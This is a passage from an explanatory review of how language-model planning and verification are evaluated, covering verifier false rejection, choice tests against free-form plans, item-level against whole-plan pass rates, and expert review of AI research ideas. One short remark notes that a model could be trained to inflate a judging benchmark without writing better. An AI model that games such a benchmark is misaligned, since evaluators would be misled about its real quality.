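Problem difficulty mainly affected the other kind of mistake, false rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Their wording suggests that this was the same verifier, but Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o for this analysis. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a verifier that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections involved the verifier making such an error in its own solution.

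A verifier that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two pick the same wrong option about half the time, so the verifier catches only about half of the wrong answers. The average of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong answers is about 25%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

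Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions, but the relationship depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, the two abilities rose together almost linearly. On hard maths problems, average accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at around 65%, however strong the verifier. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their verification accuracy differed by about 10 points. Being able to solve a problem evidently didn't always help a model detect a subtle error in a solution it hadn't written.

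Two verifiers that reasoned at length before answering showed the same main patterns, including more trouble catching strong generators' errors. All of these models are now old. A current verifier would probably catch far more of Qwen3-32B's mistakes, but current generators also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the old error rates can't be assumed to hold for a new generator and verifier.

### Why the studies disagree

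The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Li and colleagues compared models with a coin toss, West and colleagues with people, and Jiang and colleagues compared a model's choice with a random pick from its own answers. The same model could beat the coin toss, do worse than people and barely improve on the random pick.

Verification also depends on which model wrote the answer. A model that wrongly believes romesco is nut-free is likely to approve its own romesco dinner, because it uses the same belief twice. Verifiers that solve the problem themselves should have the same difficulty, since they can repeat the generator's error and take the match as confirmation. A different model may make mistakes that the verifier doesn't share, and Zhou and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that verification works particularly well between model families. Another model's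 answers can still be hard to judge, as the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 shows.

Even for simple facts, near-miss errors reduce or remove the advantage models have at judging answers over producing them. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the US music charts in a given week. The models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later. This difference shrank as the second song's date moved further from the week in question. Similarly, testing a verifier of the nut rule only on peanut butter and walnut cake would overstate its accuracy if the generator's real mistakes involve romesco and pesto, where the nuts are less obvious.

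The last difference is between knowledge and reasoning. A model can recognise a fact it can't recall, which favours judging. To find an error in a long calculation, it may have to redo the work, which removes much of the advantage. But the division isn't strict. Jiang and colleagues found almost no gain on trivia when models chose among their own answers, and a large gain when the wrong options were answers to other questions. For the dinner plan, an evaluator would need to measure the gap separately for ingredients and for whole-week planning.

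## Experiments on whether choice tests predict free-form quality

A model's score on judging plans can be useful even if the model is much better at judging plans than at writing them. If every model scored 20 points higher on picking a nut-free dinner plan than on writing one, both scores would rank the models in the same order. Substitution, which means scoring a model on discriminative tasks instead of on its own plans, relies on the two scores having this kind of regular relationship across models. Researchers have looked for it in everyday plans, chatbot answers, exam questions and stories, with mixed results.

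### Choice tests and plans from the same procedures

Rahmani and colleagues made the most direct comparison for plans, because they used the same 6,885 wikiHow procedures for their choice tests and writing tasks. They started with 10,305 candidates and had GPT-4.1 discard those that weren't real tasks, remove unnecessary steps and correct the order where needed. The median procedure has four steps.

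They turned each procedure into five diagnostic tasks, and also asked models to write the full plan from the goal alone:

| Task | What the model does | Scores | Rank correlation with valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | Chooses the final step from four options | 21.6–78.8% | 0.95 |
| Missing step | Chooses the step that fills a gap, from four options | 23.5–78.2% | 0.85 |
| Wrong step | Finds the one step that comes from another procedure | 48.0–71.1% | 0.93 |
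| Order | Puts shuffled steps back in the reference order | 16.0–63.0% | 0.96 |
| Next step | Writes the next step of a partial plan | 50.4–79.7% | 0.89 |

The first four tasks have an answer key. For the next step and the full plan, an LLM judge checked for critical failures and accepted different wording or a different order if the plan would still work. This judge was a small model that the researchers had trained to imitate GPT-5's verdicts.

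The researchers tested 12 models, two of them in two settings, for a total of 14 configurations. The share of full plans that the judge rated valid ranged from 11.2% to 92.1% across configurations. The last column of the table shows the correlation between the configurations' ranking on each task and their ranking by valid plans, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All five correlations stayed above 0.80 when the researchers kept only one setting per model, or left out GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest planner.

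These correlations are high enough that an evaluator could almost certainly tell whether a small model or a frontier model writes better plans by testing both on shuffled steps.

### Why a high correlation can fail for two particular models

Fourteen configurations make 91 possible pairs. In 85 of them, the configuration that is better at ordering steps also writes more valid plans. Some of the six exceptions are nearly ties, but one is very large:

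| Model | Finds the wrong step | Recovers the order | Writes valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49.7% | 38.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 49.9% | 35.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 16.0% | 53.6% |

Qwen3 4B scores 22 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on the ordering test, but Llama writes nearly five times as many valid plans. The wrong-step test can't distinguish Qwen3 4B from its Instruct version, although their valid-plan rates differ by 46 points.

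The correlation of 0.96 doesn't reflect the size of these failures because it uses only each configuration's rank. Qwen3 4B has the lowest rate of valid plans, at 11%, and would still rank last at 53%. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is only about 0.67 for the same two columns.

The wide range of models, from small ones with 4 billion parameters to frontier systems, also raises the correlation, because almost any test of skill would put those two groups in the right order. A spelling test would rank pupils aged 6 to 16 much as an essay competition would, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two 12-year-olds. Among the five configurations with the fewest valid plans, the rank correlation between ordering and planning is 0.3, and the ordering test ranks four of the ten pairs the wrong way round.

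Developers often need to compare similar models, such as two versions of the same one. On the missing-step test, Command A chose correctly 59.1% of the time and Command A Reasoning 43.9%, so a developer using that test would keep the older model. But 82.0% of Command A Reasoning's plans were valid, compared with 67.4% of Command A's. The test is also too hard to distinguish weaker models. Six configurations scored within four points of the 25% expected from guessing, though their valid-plan rates ranged from 11.2% to 66.2%.

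It isn't clear why Qwen3 4B's full plans failed so often. The model wrote a valid next step 64.1% of the time, so it could usually continue a plan that someone else had started. Formatting may partly explain the failures, because the researchers counted any output their software couldn't read as a failure. This rule did affect Gemini 3 Flash, which gave 440 unreadable answers to the ordering task in its less random setting and 57 in the other. Its accuracy was 58.7% in the less random setting and 59.4% in the other, but counting only readable answers would raise these to 62.7% and 59.9%, making the less random setting the more accurate one.

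A choice test can also miss a change that affects every model. Rahmani and colleagues repeated the experiment on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, adjusting for differences in topic and length. Average accuracy at finding the wrong step fell by 0.6 points, while the average share of valid plans fell by 16.2 points. The models kept roughly the same ranking on each task, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.99 between the old and new procedures. The drop in valid plans might come from memorisation of older wikiHow articles, but the new goals were also shorter and the two sets differed in other ways.

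### When another order is also correct

GPT-5.6-sol recovered the reference order for 63.0% of procedures and wrote plans that the judge accepted as valid for 92.1%. So for at least 29% of procedures, it wrote an accepted plan but didn't recover the reference order.

One reason is that many procedures have several good orders. Suppose a salad recipe says to wash the lettuce, slice the tomatoes and toss everything together. The cook can slice the tomatoes first, but the answer key contains only one order. A model that understands the recipe and has no preference for either order would be marked wrong half the time. With three interchangeable steps, it would be marked wrong five times out of six.

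Longer procedures offer more opportunities for this and for real mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol matched the reference order for 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. A score that gives partial credit for a nearly matching order fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6. The reference can also be wrong. Three people reviewed 200 of the procedures that GPT-4.1 had edited, and a majority considered 81.5% of them correct, meaning the steps were all necessary, complete and in a logical order.

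This problem can change the ranking because it doesn't lower every model's score equally. A model that has learned wikiHow's habits, such as always listing the lettuce first, would gain points without being a better planner. One remedy is to ask only about steps that depend on each other. Rahmani and colleagues cite CaT-Bench, a recipe benchmark that does this with questions about whether one step must come before another. For the family's dinners, a suitable question would be whether the oven must be hot before the salmon goes in, but not whether the lettuce comes before the tomatoes, since either order works.

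### Ranking models by how well they judge

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested whether the models that judge best also write the responses people like best. They used a different kind of choice test, in which models were given an instruction and two responses written by other models and asked which response was better.

The first experiment used GPT-4o as the authority on quality. Fifteen models answered 500 difficult, mostly technical instructions from a benchmark called Arena-Hard, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4. Each model's share of wins determined its rank as a writer. The same models then judged pairs of answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o determined their rank as judges. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 on Arena-Hard, 0.94 on WildBench, which has a more balanced mix of instructions,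 and 0.84 on AlpacaEval, which has more open-ended ones.

Part of this agreement may come from using GPT-4o in both measurements. A model whose preferences match GPT-4o's will write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also pick the same winners, even if people would judge differently. The researchers therefore built a benchmark, AlignEval, and compared its ranking of 23 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on public votes between pairs of answers. AlignEval's 2,671 pairs of answers have fixed labels, from GPT-4o in one version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other, so testing a new model requires no judge.

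| Method | Correlation with public votes | Correlation when averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judges the model's own answers | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.891 |
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.919 |

AlignEval ranks models nearly as well as a method that judges their writing, even though it doesn't use that writing. But IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model's written response follows precise instructions such as a word limit, does better alone than AlignEval. Combining the two gives a score of 0.946, only 0.027 higher than IFEval alone, so the combined score depends partly on checking what models write.

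As with the procedures, not every pair of models follows the overall correlation. The public ranked Gemma 2 27B above Mistral Small 24B, but Mistral scored 73.8 on the GPT-4o version of AlignEval and Gemma scored 47.9.

The method's results also depend on which model supplies the labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first of the 23 models with Claude's labels and tenth with GPT-4o's. An earlier version of GPT-4o ranks second with GPT-4o's labels and joint seventh with Claude's. Liu and colleagues attribute this to models favouring their own family and suggest using several labellers. When they used weaker models as the authority, especially small ones such as Llama 3 8B, the models' rankings as writers and as judges matched much less closely.

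Removing unreliable pairs was just as important. The researchers discarded every pair where GPT-4o changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two answers, which removed 50.7% of the Arena-Hard comparisons and 58.3% of those from AlpacaEval. With all pairs included, the correlations fell from 0.97 to 0.79 and from 0.84 to 0.74. The high figures therefore apply to pairs where one answer is clearly better, at least to GPT-4o, which often won't be true when a family is choosing between two decent dinner plans.

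A company could also train a model specifically to judge, which would raise the model's AlignEval score without improving its writing. Liu and colleagues consider the benchmark suitable for developers who want an honest measurement, but less suitable when someone has a reason to cheat.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports a less favourable result. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, how well models answered questions was generally only weakly correlated with how well they judged answers. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the judge used its own answer as a reference. This is to be expected, because a judge that compares everything with its own answer will judge badly whenever it answers badly. The correlation therefore depends on how an evaluator asks the model to judge, as well as on the model.

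### Options that give the answer away

As TruthfulQA showed earlier, the options in a choice test can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues found such clues in many other benchmarks by training Qwen3-4B on the options alone, then testing it on the options from questions it hadn't trained on. It scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without seeing the images or the questions. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of an older test cleaned up to remove flaws, compared with 87% on the original.

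Letting a language model write the options seems to make this worse. The trained model scored 39% on MMLU, a four-option exam benchmark, and 61% on an imitation that a language model wrote. These scores show that clues exist, but models taking the test normally may not use them. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on the options from MMLU-Pro with the special training and 23% without it.

To measure the effect on evaluation, Chandak and colleagues needed questions where they could reliably check a free-form answer. They used hard maths problems, which have a version with options and a version without, and had Qwen2.5-7B answer both. Software checked the free-form answers against the known results. The researchers then measured how well other methods agreed with that software on each problem, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

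| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Find the option the model considers most probable | 0.07 |
| Let the model choose from the options | 0.26 |
| Ask the model yes or no about each option | 0.43 |
| Have DeepSeek-V3 judge the free answer without a key | 0.72 |
| Have a small model compare the free answer with the key | 0.97 |

In 85% of the errors from ordinary multiple choice, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer. The yes-or-no version's errors are more worrying because they barely show in the totals. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from comparing free answers with the key, but an agreement of 0.43 implies that the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems. The mistakes in each direction nearly cancelled out, which might not happen with another model.

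The last method in the table, which the researchers call answer matching, also worked well on two exam benchmarks with answers in ordinary language. Even small matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching changed the model rankings. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell considerably in the rankings. On the other benchmark, GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across models.

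However, answer matching can't replace choice tests for dinner plans, because a plan has no single correct answer. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have one, which removed more than half of them. For tasks like dinner planning, they suggest using checklists or running the output instead.

Turning plans into multiple-choice questions can introduce clues to the right answer. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) did this in *APTBench* to test base models, which haven't yet had the training that lets them follow instructions and carry out long tasks. They took plans that had worked, for example for installing a piece of software, and made wrong options by removing, adding or reordering steps. This makes the original the best option, even when many other plans would also work, but a step that is obviously out of place can reveal the answer.

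Qin and colleagues found a strong correlation between base models' scores on choice questions and how well the finished versions of those models fixed software bugs. General exam scores were a poor guide, since six models with nearly equal MMLU scores differed by 30 points at fixing bugs. The correlation strengthened when the researchers removed the tasks with the longest texts, a choice that should be tested on new models. Choice questions make sense here because developers would otherwise have to finish training a model before measuring anything. They predict which base model is promising, and developers can still test the finished model directly.

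### The same ranking can hide different successes

Removing the answer options from a test doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on 150 questions about one day's news, with and without options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them, but the models stayed in the same order. A news organisation could have used either format to choose a chatbot, though the multiple-choice scores would have overstated how accurate readers would find each one.

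Results for individual questions can be much less consistent. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, compares the two formats question by question for five models. When a model chose the right option, its free-form answer to the same question averaged 53.8 points out of 100. When it chose a wrong option, the average was still 34.1. A free-form answer picked at random from the questions where the model chose correctly would outscore one from the questions where it chose wrongly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

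About 61% of the free-form answers were clearly good or clearly bad. Among these, the two formats gave different results in about 40% of cases. Usually the model chose the correct option but wrote a bad answer. Sometimes the opposite happened, so options can mislead a model as well as help it. On one question that required a summary, all five models wrote the right answer, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list.

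### Bias in chosen answers and in stories

Social bias is a harder test of whether multiple-choice questions can replace free-form evaluation, because a model can learn which option is safe. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, compared ten models on multiple-choice questions and on stories based on the same situations. In one example, a man and a woman both leave graduate school. One wants to marry and adopt children, and the other has a job opportunity, but the text doesn't say which is which.

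In the multiple-choice version, the model reads only that both people left, then answers a question about who wanted a different career. The right answer is "unknown". In the story version, the model reads a story about "one" and "the other" and continues it. GPT-4 then reads the result and identifies who did what. The researchers ran each story twice, with the man and woman in opposite orders. They called the pair neutral if both stories left the roles open, or if the model assigned the roles by the order of the names rather than by sex.

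These are the English results for five of the models:

| Model | Chooses "unknown" when the text doesn't say | Answers correctly when the text does say | Writes neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 80% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 74% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43% | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 37% | 93% | 64% |

GPT-4o is far less biased than GPT-3.5-turbo by the first column, but it wrote fewer neutral stories. Neutrality is an awkward measure of bias, because a writer who assigned the roles in each story by coin toss would be unbiased but score only 50%. Jin and colleagues therefore also calculated a bias score, the share of stories that followed the stereotype minus the share that went against it. On this measure, GPT-4o scored 0.02 on the questions and 0.16 in its stories, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.24 and 0.12. Across all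 ten models, the bias scores from the two formats had no clear relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean.

Ten models are too few to establish that the relationship is negative, and GPT-4 could have misread some of the longer stories. The tasks also differ, since a model can decline to guess when answering a question but usually has to specify who did what before it can continue a story. In the second column, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more mistakes than the older models when the text gave the answer. They may have learned to choose "unknown" too often, which could also explain the mismatch.

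*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a different effect on questions from the same bias benchmark. Five models did better when they answered in their own words than when they chose an option, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 6.7 points with options to 2.5 without them. On MMLU, the models scored 9.2 points higher with options. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the format by subtracting a fixed number of points.

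The same thing could happen with the nut rule. A model might learn to answer "can't tell without the label" whenever a question mentions a sauce. It would look careful on a choice test about romesco, but it could still put romesco on the menu when writing a dinner plan, where that answer isn't an option.

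## Plans that pass item by item and fail as a whole or in practice

Scoring a model's own plans avoids the weaknesses of choice tests, but an evaluator still has to combine many verdicts into one score. Plans B and C each passed 14 of the family's 15 checks, yet neither was usable.

### Averaging the checks or requiring all of them

In travel planning, the habit of reporting both numbers goes back to a benchmark from 2024. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, asked language models to plan trips of three, five or seven days. The benchmark has 1,225 requests, and for each one a person had written at least one plan that worked. Programs checked eight common-sense requirements, such as not visiting the same attraction twice, along with the user's own requirements, such as a budget or a hotel that allows pets. Xie and colleagues then calculated two pass rates:

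$$\text{micro} = \frac{\text{checks passed, over all plans}}{\text{checks that apply, over all plans}} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\text{plans that pass every check}}{\text{all plans}}$$

Suppose a generator writes ten dinner plans that together fail 10 of 150 checks. Its micro rate, the share of checks passed, is 93%. Its macro rate, the share of plans that pass every check, is 0% if each plan has one failure and 90% if all ten failures are in the same plan. The family would much prefer the second case, but the micro rate is the same in both.

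The micro rate also gives more weight to plans with more requirements, since a request with 20 checks counts as much as four requests with five checks each. Xie and colleagues calculated the macro rate separately for common sense and for the user's requirements, and a plan had to pass both groups of checks to count towards the final pass rate. If 60% of plans pass the first group and 50% pass the second, the final rate could be anything from 10% to 50%.

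GPT-4 wrote a fully acceptable plan for 0.6% of requests, and the other four models wrote none. Poor coordination explains only part of this. The models had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants themselves, and some got stuck in loops. The researchers had also reset each budget to match the cost of the human's plan, which left fewer workable plans.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the two rates are still far apart. When Zhao and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the benchmark in 2026, its plans met 81% of the requirements on average, and 29% of the plans met all of them. Papers on newer systems, such as *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), still report both rates.

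### Travel plans that are nearly right

*DeepPlanning*, published in January 2026, has harder travel tasks that require a minute-by-minute schedule for a trip of up to a week. A plan gets a common-sense score based on the 21 coded checks described earlier, and a personal score of 1 if it meets all of the user's requests and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two. A plan is fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

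The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, had a composite score of 85.8, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. In March, the *DeepPlanning* leaderboard added newer models:

| Model | Composite score | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.8 | 35.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 83.2 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus (without thinking) | 81.6 | 26.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 75.1 | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 62.8 | 13.8% |
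| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 5.9% |

GPT-5.2 ranks first by composite score, but a traveller would be much better off with Claude 4.6 Opus. The common-sense scores help explain why. Claude failed slightly more of the eight common-sense headings per plan, 1.11 on average compared with 0.92 for GPT-5.2, but its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. They occurred in 38.5% of Claude's plans, at an average of 2.9 failed headings per faulty plan, while GPT-5.2's were spread over 65% of its plans, at an average of 1.4.

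The composite scores of these two models differ by only 2.6 points, which may be noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which tested small models on the same travel tasks, treats gaps under 3.5 points between four-run averages as noise. The gap in fully correct plans is 26.5 points, far too large to dismiss as noise.

The benchmark's developers examined 140 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Opus, 80 on travel and 60 on shopping. The most common problem was failing to fit the parts together, with 101 such errors in travel and 52 in shopping (one attempt could contain several). Each activity or product could look fine by itself, but activities overlapped, one day didn't connect to the next, or the model missed the combination of products and coupons that gave the lowest price. The model also made 86 travel errors involving unstated limits, such as booking a flight for four people when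 only two seats were left.

In the shopping tasks, a fully correct answer must match one particular cart exactly, so the strict score also depends on the answer key. The March update changed several tasks and corrected some wrong answers in the key. GPT-5.2's share of fully correct carts rose from 54.2% to 61.4% after the update.

More recent results on the benchmark show that the two measures can change by very different amounts. In *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 repeatedly edited the prompts, tools and workflow that a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, used for planning. The smaller model's composite score on travel rose from 76.5 to 87.8, while its share of fully correct plans rose from 25.0% to 64.4%. Half of the 120 test tasks had also guided the editing, but the improvement held on the other half, where the share of plans with any error fell from 73.3% to 34.6%. On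 shopping, an older editing method called GEPA lowered the share of requested products in the cart by less than one percentage point and the share of fully correct carts by eight.

### What happens as the checklist grows

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark covers many more kinds of planning, from hiring to power supply, in 467 tasks. GPT-5.4 had the best results, reported earlier, meeting 92% of items and getting 63% of whole plans right. The relative gap is even larger for weaker models. Qwen3-32B met 30% of items on average but got a whole plan right only 0.27% of the time. The average share of items met can also change when the share of whole plans right doesn't. GPT-5.4 met 84.6% of items at its high reasoning setting and 90.0% at medium, but got about 58% of whole plans right at both.

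Whole-plan success was lowest on the longest checklists. GPT-5.4 passed 63.4% of tasks with two to six items and 40.0% of those with 15 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.1% of single-item tasks and 20.0% of those with the longest checklists. *TREK* (2026), a travel benchmark, cites a similar difficulty with larger tasks in the older NATURAL PLAN benchmark, where every model solved fewer than 5% of the ten-city trips.

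Multiplying item success rates would overstate how much GPT-5.4's results vary with checklist length. If it met each item independently 92.35% of the time, it would pass about 85% of two-item tasks and 30% of 15-item tasks, but its actual pass rates vary less. A short checklist may contain one very demanding item, such as finding the best possible schedule, and mistakes on a long one may cluster in the same plans. The group with the longest checklists may also be small, since both of its reported rates are exact multiples of 20%.

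Grading errors could also explain part of the decline on long checklists. A language model judged these plans, and if it wrongly failed 1% of good items, it would fail 14% of perfect 15-item plans.

### Solving every step but not the problem

A failed plan doesn't show whether the model lacked one of the necessary skills or had them all but couldn't combine them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, using maths problems. For each problem, GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap of intermediate results, called milestones, leading towards the solution. A program could check the answer to each milestone.

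The researchers then tested six other models in two ways. In the first, a model answered each milestone as a separate question. In the second, it attempted the full problem with increasing help from an "oracle", a source that is supposed to be always right. The model first received no help, then the roadmap, then the roadmap with every milestone's answer filled in. The oracle never supplied the last step, which would have given away the solution. Models had eight attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

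A problem falls into the composition gap if the model solves every milestone separately but never solves the full problem, even when given the answers to all of them. Across the six models, 33% to 48% of the 354 problems fell into this gap, and it was the largest of the study's five failure categories for every model.

The researchers deliberately selected problems where an early Qwen model could do the milestones but not the whole, so these percentages don't apply to maths problems in general. Some of the problems became solvable when the researchers allowed longer answers. GPT-5.5 reviewed the failures and attributed 22% to 29% of each model's composition gap to grading errors, such as the grading program failing to read correct answers. Without those cases, the gap is 24% to 37% of problems.

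The remaining cases probably still include some that are not real composition failures. Wang and colleagues gave 18 problems they had labelled as real composition failures, along with all the milestone answers, to a different model of similar size, which solved 16 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, and some roadmaps elsewhere in the set omitted a necessary step. But at least one example is hard to attribute to such errors. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts, received both answers, and then failed the full problem eight times. Another model solved it six times out of eight with the same help.

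The gap may be smaller when the parts are easier to reuse. In a trial with ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help and 88.8% when the model received the roadmap and working code for the parts. Dinner planning probably lies in between. A model can identify romesco as containing nuts, add up prices correctly and choose quick recipes, but it must also meet all of these requirements in the same seven dinners. Similarly, Qwen3 4B could usually write a valid next step for an everyday procedure but rarely a valid plan.

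### Where item scores are more useful

A whole-plan score is little help in improving a planner. If 65% of travel plans fail, the score doesn't show the developer whether to work on opening hours, transport or the budget. Paul and colleagues gave their editing model the most frequent categories of error, taken from the benchmark's separate checks. Without this information, the average match with the correct cart in a shopping test fell from 90.4% to 87.7%. That is a small difference, since the higher score varied by about two points between runs. But the categories also showed where the improvement came from. On travel, for example, the share of plans with an inconsistent route fell from 16.7% to 1.7%.

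Zhao and colleagues' classification of failed plans is useful in the same way. Depending on the model, wrong calculations or assignments were the main error in 61% to 84% of failures, and bad formatting was the main error in at most 3.4%, so fixing formatting would help very little.

Partial credit also separates models that all score close to zero on whole plans. In *DeepPlanning*'s original results, eight of the 25 model configurations wrote no fully correct travel plans, but their composite scores ranged from 24.7 to 50.1. Likewise, when Paul and colleagues used their method on Mistral Medium 3.5, its composite score rose from 32 to 42, while its share of fully correct plans stayed at 1.6%, or about two of the 120. The higher composite score is evidence that the edits had an effect, although a traveller would have noticed hardly any benefit.

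Item scores can also be more repeatable. One wrong verdict on a 15-item checklist changes the share of items passed by about seven percentage points, but it can change the whole-plan verdict from pass to fail. Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They had a second model write its own roadmaps for their maths problems, then compared the failure category each problem fell into under the two sets of roadmaps. The categories matched on 29 of 39 problems when the researchers scored the fraction of milestones solved, and on only 22 when a model had to solve every milestone.

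The average is still a poor estimate of how many plans somebody could use. Item scores are useful for finding faults, and the whole-plan rate is useful for deciding whether to rely on the generator. Reporting the number of faults per failed plan also helps, because it shows how much repair the failures need. A plan that fails only because of one expensive ingredient may take a minute to fix.

### The right object and the wrong part

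Requiring every check to pass helps only with faults that the checks cover, and experiments on improvised tools show that a plausibility check covers very little. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models about 14,000 household problems in which the usual tool was missing. Someone might need to open a sealed box without a knife, and a key would work because its tip is hard and narrow. The model received a list of objects with the properties of each part, and had to choose an object and one of its parts, then explain how to use that part.

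On average, the models chose the intended object 51.5% of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19.1% of the time. When they had the right object, they therefore chose the right part 37% of the time. This is well above guessing, since objects in the researchers' collection have about seven parts on average, but checking only whether the object was sensible would have missed the errors in choosing a part.

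Explanations could be wrong even when both choices were right. A language model rated those answers from 1 to 5, and they averaged 3.59 for whether the action seemed feasible, 3.20 for whether it relied on the object's real properties, and 3.03 for overall correctness. Models were particularly likely to overlook whether the tool would work on its target, such as whether the target was soft enough to cut. In a dinner plan, the equivalent might be heating Wednesday's lasagne in a toaster. The idea might pass a quick check because a toaster produces heat and isn't an oven, but the dish won't fit in the slots.

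The models that chose best did not explain best, so ranking them by choices alone gives a different order from ranking them by explanations alone. Qwen3-32B found the right object and part 25.9% of the time, compared with 18.2% for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's explanations scored 3.87 for correctness and Qwen's scored 2.65.

GPT-5.2 also created the objects' descriptions, the problems and the intended answers, which makes the low success rates less certain. A language model checked that no other available object or part was clearly better than the intended one, but a second-best solution can still open the box, and the benchmark would count it as wrong.

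### Ideas that experts approved and then tried

Some faults appear only when someone carries out the plan. *WorldTravel*, another travel benchmark, points out that one long queue can make the rest of an itinerary impossible. Most planning benchmarks check plans against a database but don't carry them out.

For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, experts had reviewed written proposals without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the AI's ideas higher scores. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, 19 from people and 24 from the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the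 ideas came from.

These are the average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. After the work was done, the AI's ideas also scored lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, these differences were not statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's initial advantage disappeared, but weaker evidence that its ideas were worse.

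Changes made by the people carrying out the ideas don't seem to explain the result. Si and colleagues reviewed every change and found about three per idea in both groups, all to details such as the choice of dataset. The AI did tend to propose studies that were too expensive. One of its ideas impressed a reviewer because it would have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers. The person carrying it out used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the AI's ideas were changed in this way, but leaving them out didn't affect the result.

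The reviewers' comments suggest a more important reason. When reading a proposal, reviewers often judged how good the research would be if the method worked. When reading the finished paper, they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that few had mentioned at the proposal stage. A better checklist could have caught some of these problems in advance, for example with an item on whether the project could afford its human raters, but no checklist could have established whether the method would beat a simpler one.

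The study has limits beyond its size. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the AI system is now very old. Different groups of reviewers judged the proposals and the resulting four-page papers, and the two tasks aren't quite the same. Vagueness is also a way for a plan to fail, but the researchers excluded one project because its idea was too vague to carry out.

Trying every idea isn't realistic when each takes 100 hours, so someone still has to choose among the written proposals. But the scores before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI proposals rated more exciting tended to lead to papers rated less exciting. Choosing the highest-rated proposals might therefore have done little better than choosing at random. The family can test its plan more easily, by cooking one of the dinners and timing it.

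## Tests of checking pipelines against known answers and human reviewers

To test a verifier, the family needs dinner plans it already knows are good or bad. Researchers test verifiers the same way on exam answers, proofs and computer tasks, comparing the verifier's verdicts with true verdicts from answer keys, programs or people.

### How UQ's validators work

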